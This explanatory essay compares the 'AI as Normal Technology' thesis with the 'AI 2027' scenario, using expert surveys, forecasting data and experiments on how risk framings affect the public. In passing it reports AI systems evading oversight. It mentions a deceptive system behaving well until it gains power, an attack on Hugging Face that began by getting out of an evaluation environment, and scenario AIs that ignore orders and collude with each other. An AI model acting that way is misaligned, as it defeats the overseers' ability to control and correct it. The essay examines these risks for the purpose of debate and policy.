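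Radiology shows that AI's performance on tasks is a poor guide to employment, but it is weaker evidence that people will keep the jobs supervising AI. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura asks why AI couldn't learn to manage other AI systems, given enough recordings of people doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can refuse to let it. They expect firms to have strong business reasons not to use AI without oversight, and they want regulation to add to those reasons where necessary. Their prediction that people will stay in control therefore depends partly on whether people follow their policy advice.

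Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI with harmful goals. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone gave it something important to do. Systems have to earn responsibility by behaving well in small matters, so the bad ones should fail early. A deceptive system could behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI also helps people to detect.

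Alexander and his co-authors think such controls will work only while AI is roughly as clever as people. In their AI Futures Project reply, they borrow the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from Mossad. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. Alexander and his co-authors conclude that it's better not to have an AI much cleverer than people as an enemy in the first place, which means solving alignment.

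In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. July's attack on Hugging Face is awkward for this view because it began during an evaluation, which is supposed to catch misbehaviour. They could fairly reply that people designed the test environment, and that leaving a way out of it gave the system power. If so, AI companies need to control their own experiments at least as carefully as a hospital controls what it buys.

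### Resilience as policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments face a dilemma, because defending against a superintelligence would require concentrating control of AI in a few hands, while defending against terrorists, monopolists and would-be autocrats who use AI calls for spreading power out. A policy halfway between the two could fail at both. They therefore favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with shocks that nobody can predict in detail.

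"AI as Normal Technology" argues that defenses against misuse should mostly sit outside the model. One example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. An advertiser and a thief can make the same request for a persuasive email, so training a model to refuse would block honest users and barely slow the thieves. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. The paper likewise favors screening orders for the materials of biological weapons over restricting the knowledge in models. Defenders can also use AI, and Google has used language models to look for flaws in open-source software.

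Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping the most capable AI away from most people. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, takes them to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature. They do oppose licensing and bans, but that reading is too broad because they call greater transparency helpful whatever the danger turns out to be.

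The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but doesn't share their calm about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that growth and unemployment look as they would with a normal technology, but that AI acquires dangerous abilities even its developers don't foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling some products.

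In their answer, also from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. The twelve years in the hospital example protect people from sudden unemployment but not from hackers. Safety from hackers depends on whether defenders move faster, and that depends largely on governments. Even on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, governments have yet to build the resilience this requires. The two complain of "sclerosis in the federal government" and warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events may force them into harsher and less effective measures.

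Alexander's team adds that resilience fails if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned, because giving the defender better AI then doesn't help. In the worst ending of their scenario, the American and Chinese systems ignore their orders and make a deal with each other.

### AI 2027 and automated research

That scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, which offers a third way of seeing AI, notes that the columnist Ezra Klein used the two works to represent "two different visions of how these next years will unfold".

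*AI 2027* depends on one feedback loop, in which AI companies use their best models to do AI research and the resulting better models do the next round of research faster. No hospital committee or regulator slows this down, because the company that builds a model is also its first user. According to the AI Futures Project reply, governments and armed forces would be the other early users who matter. A company with superintelligence could use it to remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

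The last few tasks matter so much because the work AI can't do limits the speed of the whole project. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of it almost instantly. The project still takes 20 days, so research goes five times faster. If AI can do 95 days' worth, it goes twenty times faster. If AI can do everything, the only limits left are computing power and the time that experiments take. Progress could therefore look ordinary for years while AI took over most of the work, then speed up sharply as it took over the rest. Alexander and his co-authors expect the curve to be continuous but very steep, like the face of Everest.

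Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research will speed up so much. AI researchers have a history of crowding into the same ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the approach behind nearly all of today's systems. Computing power costs money, and some abilities may require data that AI can get only by acting in the real world. But their main objection is that self-improvement improves only a system's technical design, not the laws, institutions and habits that limit what the system can do. That is why they hardly discussed the subject in the original essay, which surprised Alexander.

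They have since given it more weight. In September 2025 the guide applied the thesis even to AI that improved itself, but acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement succeeded. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, was calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. That condition narrows the forecast, though he still didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

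The condition is no longer remote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company once wrote all the code, then copied snippets from chatbots, then had agents write and edit entire files. This trend helped lead Amodei to call for a slower pace in September. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't prove that the loop will close. It does show that companies are handing over the easier 80 days, but by the arithmetic above, the last 20 matter most.

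### Why the authors warn against mixing

Many readers have looked for a position halfway between the two accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard because each account is a connected set of beliefs about how technology changes society, and combining pieces of both risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For example, someone might accept that AI will soon do all AI research and become far more capable than people, but then use the hospital timetable to argue that little will happen for thirty years. That timetable was based on people doing the work of adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong altogether rather than slightly.

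The warning applies only to stories that blend the two accounts. Someone can give each account a 50 percent chance without contradiction, and Thompson, who accepts one half of the thesis, is also being consistent. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that a reader can coherently accept either their economic argument, which is about diffusion, or their safety argument, which is about control, without the other.

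Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view to people who want a moderate one. They say it counts as sceptical only in the "Silicon Valley bubble", since their essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence and their expectations for its effect on work are towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. Their forecast is moderate, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. On safety, they are close to one end of the debate, since they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the dangers they discuss.

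### The joint statement, one year on

In November 2025 the two teams published a list of things they agreed on in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together, wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

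Both teams accept that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. As long as AI can do only some tasks, people can move to the others, and whatever AI can't do slows down everything else. Strong AGI would take over those tasks too, so both teams accept that it would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.

Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all later than their estimates when *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They don't think anyone can create strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, at the real world's pace.

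A year later, the shared expectations have a mixed record. Both teams thought that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and the world would look basically as it did in 2025. Thompson's economic figures from May 2026 fit that. Some other expectations are too weak to test. For example, neither team would be much surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris, and no outcome could prove that wrong.

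They also expected that before strong AGI, AI couldn't work autonomously for long periods. This now looks wrong. In May 2026 two of the signatories, Kapoor and Narayanan, and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised the claim on several grounds, including that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't released the code. But they also saw mounting evidence that agents can work for "very long periods of time" on some tasks without getting stuck.

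Both teams' clearest miss was their prediction that AI in early 2029 would not be able to independently discover new science. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

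The model worked independently even though people chose the problems, just as a student who proves a theorem that her supervisor suggested has still proved it herself. The choice of problems is therefore a weak defence of the forecast. Both teams had agreed to the forecast, though the *AI 2027* team "only barely", and in mathematics it failed more than two years early.

It counts for less against the normal technology thesis. Proving a theorem requires no patients, roads or factories, and a computer can check the proof. Mathematics is therefore more like chess than medicine, and Narayanan and Kapoor always expected AI to do best where it can practise easily and mistakes do no harm. But AI research has a good deal in common with mathematics, which is a problem for their thesis. Much of it consists of code and calculations that a computer can test quickly, although the largest experiments are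 slow and expensive.

### Does "normal" mislead?

Critics on several sides object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, and disputes that this could be called normal. Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts many of the points about benchmarks and slow adoption but thinks they serve to play down AI's impact, despite the disclaimers. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education, objects from the opposite direction. To a teacher who doesn't want AI in the classroom, "normal" can sound like advice to get used to it.

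Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They write that they would ideally have called the essay "AI as Technology", but that title wouldn't have shown what they were arguing against. They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that it is mundane or predictable. The harm that some chatbots did to users' mental health surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted hadn't appeared by September 2025.

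That answers the complaint that they think AI is trivial, but it doesn't quite answer the forum post. Managers who installed electric motors still decided what the factory would make. If managers start leaving that decision to AI, the history of electric motors may be a poor guide, even if the change comes slowly.

### What could prove the thesis wrong

In August 2025, many people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 took a new interest in the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor told them they might have misunderstood it. They don't claim that AI will stop improving, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their thesis. They also call their central claim very weak and, to many readers, almost tautological, which raises the question of whether anything could count against it.

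It helps to separate the framework from the forecasts. The framework holds that AI affects the world through its use and that people can influence how they use it. Almost nothing could refute this, and the authors of *AI 2027* needn't deny it, since their companies also put AI to use. The forecasts say that the large effects will take decades and that people can keep control without drastic measures. These can fail, and Narayanan and Kapoor have said roughly how:

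- If companies build and deploy strong AGI by about 2035, the view "has failed and/or is no longer useful", in the words of the joint statement.
- If AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the thesis is more likely to be wrong.
- They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
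- They predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever mistakes are very costly, as in medicine.

The prediction about elections is the easiest to test, and Alexander's team at the AI Futures Project challenged it. The best forecasters in 1980 were pundits. Since then, carefully selected amateurs, then teams, then teams with software have each done better, and Alexander's team sees no reason why today's record should be the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability is not fixed by biology and grows as people's tools improve. They think forecasting differs from chess because the events being forecast are partly random, so extra calculation soon stops helping.

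But this answer weakens the test. If the human team can use any AI, it can copy the AI's forecasts, so AI can never clearly outperform it. In the original prediction, people could use only "simple automated tools", and a fair test would have to keep that limit.

To get better evidence, the two researchers also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. Researchers could then measure how quickly the field changes. The thesis would look strong if lawyers or radiologists still worked much as before five years after AI crossed the threshold, and weak if their work changed completely in one year.

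Slow adoption so far can't settle whether AI is a normal technology. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel writes that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel, 2026). He may well be right, but *AI 2027* also predicts gradual diffusion until strong AGI is close, so his observation fits both accounts. The two differ much more about what happens inside AI companies as AI takes over the last parts of research. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves called for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. Those systems would have to measure how much each generation of models speeds up research on the next, which can't be measured from adoption in hospitals and law firms.

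## Whether the truth is likely to lie between the extremes

Many people who have never heard of Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to turn out moderately, for a simpler reason. People have predicted ruin and paradise for centuries, and neither has come. The Algorithmic Bridge's *(M)ending the World*, an essay on the AI debate, makes this case with the help of the writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks that the world mostly going on as it has is "always the best bet you can make". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

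1. Past predictions that a technology would ruin or perfect the world mostly failed.
2. Predictions about AI belong with those cases.
3. So AI will probably bring something in between.

### What failed predictions prove

The first premise is true, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because only survivors get to look back. If the inhabitants of a thousand planets each invented five technologies, and each technology had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 31 planets would survive all five. Historians on those planets could point to five failed prophecies of doom, just as historians on a perfectly safe planet could.

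Survival may still be some evidence of safety. If fifty marksmen in a firing squad all miss, the prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to, even though he could not have observed the alternative. Philosophers disagree about how far to discount such evidence. But a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it, so the fact that no machine has caused one is some evidence about how dangerous machines are. Predictions of utopia don't raise this problem, because people would be alive to see whether it arrived. The historical record therefore counts more heavily against the utopian framing than against the catastrophic one.

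The odds of winning deBoer's bet also depend on how long it runs. Someone who bet every January since 1800 that the coming year would be much like the last would have won nearly every time, but would have been badly wrong about the two centuries as a whole.

The second premise needs its own support. Jerry Kaplan, who in 1979 earned one of the first doctorates in AI, calls fears of extinction "complete and absolute nonsense" in an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He thinks AI has risks "like any powerful technology". He may be right, but he assumes that AI belongs in the same class as earlier technologies. AI could be classed with the steam engine, or with the arrival of a more capable competitor, which has often gone badly for whoever was there first. The failed predictions aren't a reason to class it with the steam engine, though Narayanan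 and Kapoor do give reasons for doing so.

Suppose both premises hold anyway, and that people have introduced 100 powerful technologies without a global catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next technology causes a global catastrophe is then 1/102, or about 1 percent. So the record supports expecting a moderate outcome, but it doesn't make the chance of catastrophe negligible.

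The Algorithmic Bridge compares superintelligence to a button with a tiny chance of solving every problem and an equally tiny chance of killing everyone, and infers that the overwhelming majority of futures must lie between these extremes. This follows only because the example assumes that both extremes are very unlikely. Having many more possible outcomes in the middle doesn't make a middle outcome likely either. A tossed coin could in principle come to rest at any angle, but it almost always lands flat.

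### When splitting the difference works

Some people argue, without appealing to history, that because one side says AI will kill everyone and the other says it will save everyone, the truth must be somewhere in the middle. This is the argument to moderation, which infers that a claim is true because it lies between two extremes, and it is a fallacy when nothing else supports the claim. If one engineer says a bridge will hold a lorry and another says it won't, their disagreement is no reason to think the bridge can hold only half the lorry's weight.

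Averaging different estimates is sound when people's errors are independent and centred on the true value. Suppose 100 people guess the weight of an ox, each is typically 50 kilograms out, and they guess too high as often as too low. Their average will typically be only 5 kilograms out, because the typical error is divided by the square root of the number of guesses. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give this as a reason why a large survey might be informative even if most of its participants forecast badly.

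This calculation fails when people share the same mistakes. If a fraction *c* of the variance in their errors comes from a common source, the typical error of the average of *n* guesses is 50 × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*) kilograms. With a quarter of the variance shared, the average of 100 guesses is still off by about 25 kilograms, and a million more guesses would barely reduce the error. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a survey question about extinction to 241 models from 33 developers. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent judges, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes earlier surveys on the same question.

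Estimates of AI risk often fail the other condition too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for "doom" that run from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence. The midpoint is about 50 percent, which hardly anyone would call moderate. The two figures reflect incompatible theories of what AI will be like, not different errors in measuring the same thing. People on such lists also don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

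Taking the midpoint also rewards exaggeration. The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that many experts overstate their beliefs to influence policy. If so, a reader who takes the midpoint gives more influence to the side that overstates more.

### The case for outcomes at the ends

Some people think a moderate outcome is the least likely. They expect AI progress either to stall, because of technical limits or a deliberate halt, or to accelerate once AI does most AI research. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, gave forecasters a concrete version of the second scenario, in which AI improves as much every year as it did in the three years up to GPT-5.

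A simple model shows why there might be little between the extremes. Suppose the first round of automated research improves AI by one unit, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. If *r* is below 1, the total gain is 1/(1 − *r*) units. If *r* is 0.5, AI improves by 2 units and then levels off. If *r* is 0.9, it improves by 10. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something outside the model stops them. Gains between 10 and 100 units require *r* to be between 0.9 and 0.99, which is a narrow range.

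The next step in the argument is that a superintelligence could give people nearly everything they want or take nearly everything they have, depending on whether it shared their aims. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this forecast, but they also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong altogether, which fits the same all-or-nothing pattern.

The model's weak point is that *r* may change. It could start above 1 and fall as the easy discoveries ran out or chips became scarce, producing a burst of progress and then a plateau. Companies and governments can also try to keep *r* low, as Amodei proposes.

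The inference from AI's abilities to its effects on people's lives is weaker still. Very capable AI could cure most diseases and also entrench a dictatorship, or make some countries rich and leave others behind. Ruling out such mixed outcomes requires assuming that a single system, or several with the same aims, will end up in control of everything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for something close to that, but people can expect fast progress without accepting it.

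### Two worked examples

The clustered view matters because it changes what an average means. Suppose the chance of a very good outcome is 45 percent, of a catastrophe 45 percent, and of a moderate outcome 10 percent. Score these outcomes 100, 0 and 50. The average is

0.45 × 100 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.10 × 50 = 50,

which is exactly the score of the moderate outcome, although that is the least likely of the three. The median is 50 as well. A government that planned for the average would be planning for something that had a 90 percent chance of not happening. Someone who gave the moderate outcome 90 percent and each extreme 5 percent would also get an average of 50, so this number can't distinguish her from a person who believes almost the opposite.

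In the second example, a moderate outcome really is the most likely, with a probability of 94 percent, compared with 5 percent for a very good outcome and 1 percent for extinction. A proposed safety rule would halve the chance of extinction, but it would also delay new medicines, causing 10 million deaths. Since about eight billion people are alive, cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves 40 million lives in expectation. That is four times the number lost to the delay, so the rule is worth having, even though there is a 199 in 200 chance that it would cause those deaths without preventing extinction.

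In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way about whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He isn't sure how worried to be and explicitly doesn't argue for any particular level of concern, but he calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That easily justifies some research, but not the rule in the example, which would lose 10 million lives.

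Critics object that such reasoning can justify anything. In one example, a stranger demands your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can keep raising the number until the expected benefit outweighs the loss of your wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God. The Algorithmic Bridge makes a similar complaint about AI, that extreme outcomes, however unlikely, crowd out every ordinary concern.

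The "Pascal's mugging" objection is strong when someone multiplies a probability that nobody can estimate by a number that nobody can check. It is much weaker when the probability is 1 percent. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and this is considered reasonable. A very small chance that a measure will prevent a catastrophe also tends to come with a small chance that it will cause one. Delaying AI development, for example, might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also let a more reckless government build the technology first. Without evidence about which is more likely, multiplying probabilities by outcomes can't show whether to delay. The argument for acting therefore needs evidence that the danger is real and that the measure would reduce it.

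### What researchers and forecasters say

The best-known evidence about the size of the danger is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, published in full in January 2024. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15 percent. In one question, AI Impacts asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the probability of five long-run outcomes. On average, they gave 23 percent to "extremely good", 29 to "on balance good", 21 to neutral, 18 to "on balance bad" and 9 to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

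These researchers put about two thirds of their probability between the extremes, which counts against the clustered view as a description of expert opinion. But a third is still a lot to put on the extremes, and 64 percent of participants gave both extremes some chance.

AI Impacts also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", giving each of three random groups a different version of the question. Other researchers have since asked other people similar questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar and the institute divide them into 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. The institute's newest figures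 come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of its standing panel in May and June.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control AI | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
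| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same as the first question | 40–60% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |

The first two rows can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Wording affects estimates even more outside the field. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events.

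The Harvard figure mostly reflects self-selection, since people who attend an evening event about AI and extinction are likely to be worried already. However, that survey was also taken more than two years later and used a slightly different question.

Critics suspected something similar of AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links such work to the effective altruism movement and reports the familiar objection that speculative dangers distract people from present harms. That is a complaint about priorities and doesn't show that the figures are wrong. The survey's 15 percent response rate is a better reason for doubt. But AI Impacts found that most groups were about equally likely to take part, and that 56 percent of researchers with more than 10,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.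 Only about one participant in ten had thought a great deal about AI's effects on society, so few were committed campaigners, but most were also answering outside their expertise.

Those answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35 percent said slower progress would make them more optimistic. The questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

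The institute's panel is more useful for following changes because it includes many of the same people each time. In spring 2026 the institute asked them how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of other technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts thought an impact like electricity's was the most likely, at 35 percent. They gave a 24 percent chance to one like agriculture's and 11 percent to one like the rise of human beings. These two larger impacts also add up to 35 percent, so the experts thought AI was as likely to exceed electricity as to match it. Experts and superforecasters had both raised their estimates since the previous summer.

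### Sceptics and worriers in the same study

In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether better arguments would bring such estimates together, using 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI (Rosenberg, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, while the concerned group, all experts on the subject, put it at 20 percent. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds.

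Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to even one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. The two sides had similar expectations for the next few years, so little that happened in those years could settle their dispute.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The definition also mattered. For the 2100 question, the institute counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. This excluded an AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless.

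There is no obvious middle figure between 0.12 and 20 percent. Their ordinary average is about 10 percent, while their geometric average, which compares the figures by ratio, is about 1.5 percent. The danger is not trivial even at the sceptics' figure, since a 0.12 percent chance of extinction today would mean almost 10 million expected deaths.

Superforecasters have a better track record at prediction than the experts, which is a reason to prefer their figure. But that record comes mostly from questions whose answers were known within a year or so, and nobody has a track record of predicting the effects of superintelligence. The experts know more about AI, but many of them probably entered the field because they were already worried.

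### What the medians hide

A median can hide disagreement, because few people may have given answers close to it. AI Impacts asked 299 researchers whether they accepted the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance", but only 24 percent gave that answer, while 29 percent thought the argument likely to be right and 47 percent thought it unlikely. Researchers are therefore divided on the question that matters most to the clustered view, although the median makes them look undecided.

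The median also doesn't show how high some estimates are. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, but their mean was 16 percent because a minority gave figures far above the rest. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

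Medians for separate questions can't be combined into one picture of the future either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if progress is rapid, the panel's median expert expects Americans born in 2100 to live to 95 and people around the world to be about as satisfied with their lives in 2040 as they are now. These forecasts suggest a mixed and rather moderate future, but a central forecast of life expectancy doesn't show the 10 percent chance that the median expert gives, in the same scenario, to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

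Sometimes a reported figure doesn't measure what it seems to. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeats an early result from the panel, that experts saw only a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked them to predict what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match, not to estimate its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out.

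One early result suggests that the panel's middle estimates of AI's abilities may be too low. In spring 2026 the experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR had already measured 3.1 hours. If progress is closer to the panel's rapid scenario than to its slow one, the experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is closer to 10 percent than to 2 percent.

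## How alarming and hopeful accounts affect the public

Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still advise against saying so in public. That advice depends on how audiences react, which researchers can test. Critics of the catastrophic framing say it distracts people from present harms and makes them give up or turn against those warning them. They also say both the catastrophic and utopian framings help AI companies by making their products sound more important than they are. They say utopian talk in particular also weakens support for regulation. The evidence on distraction is fairly good, but it is much thinner on the other claims.

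### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disagrees with the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Each person in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate risks, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then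 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

The existential headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, as if about one reader in four had moved up a step. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Most rose slightly:

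| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change in Study 1 or 2 | Change in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how much people thought immediate harms would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if the headlines had no effect, about three of the tests would still look significant by chance at the usual threshold. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051. It didn't recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each to rate every statement instead of one. Of the six changes in the table, only the rise of 0.18 survived the correction.

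A few alarming headlines don't seem to make people forget AI's present harms, at least for the length of a survey. But survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, while newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have a limited number of inspectors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, says the experiments count against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leave open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulators' priorities.

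In 2023 the subject was discussed in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*. But the European Union adopted its AI Act the following year, and *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that the law mainly addresses present harms. The alarm evidently did not prevent at least one large law on present harms, although nobody can know what the law would have contained without it.

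### Fatalism and indifference

Another worry is that people who hear they may all die will stop listening. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, base this worry on terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding or dismissing them. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers want the public to press for AI regulation, and think that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then lose it.

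An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. It did better among 18- to 24-year-olds, but even they ranked it fourth out of six.

This method ranks messages without showing whether any of them works. If a message about jobs persuaded 20 people in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction persuaded 15, the extinction message could rank last and still be worth using. Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a case that is awkward for their theory, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and raised public concern. They explain that many people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war wasn't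 an abstract danger to them. This is plausible, but it implies that talk of catastrophe can raise concern when people have something real to compare it with.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology entrepreneur new to AI safety, describes a British trial that came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

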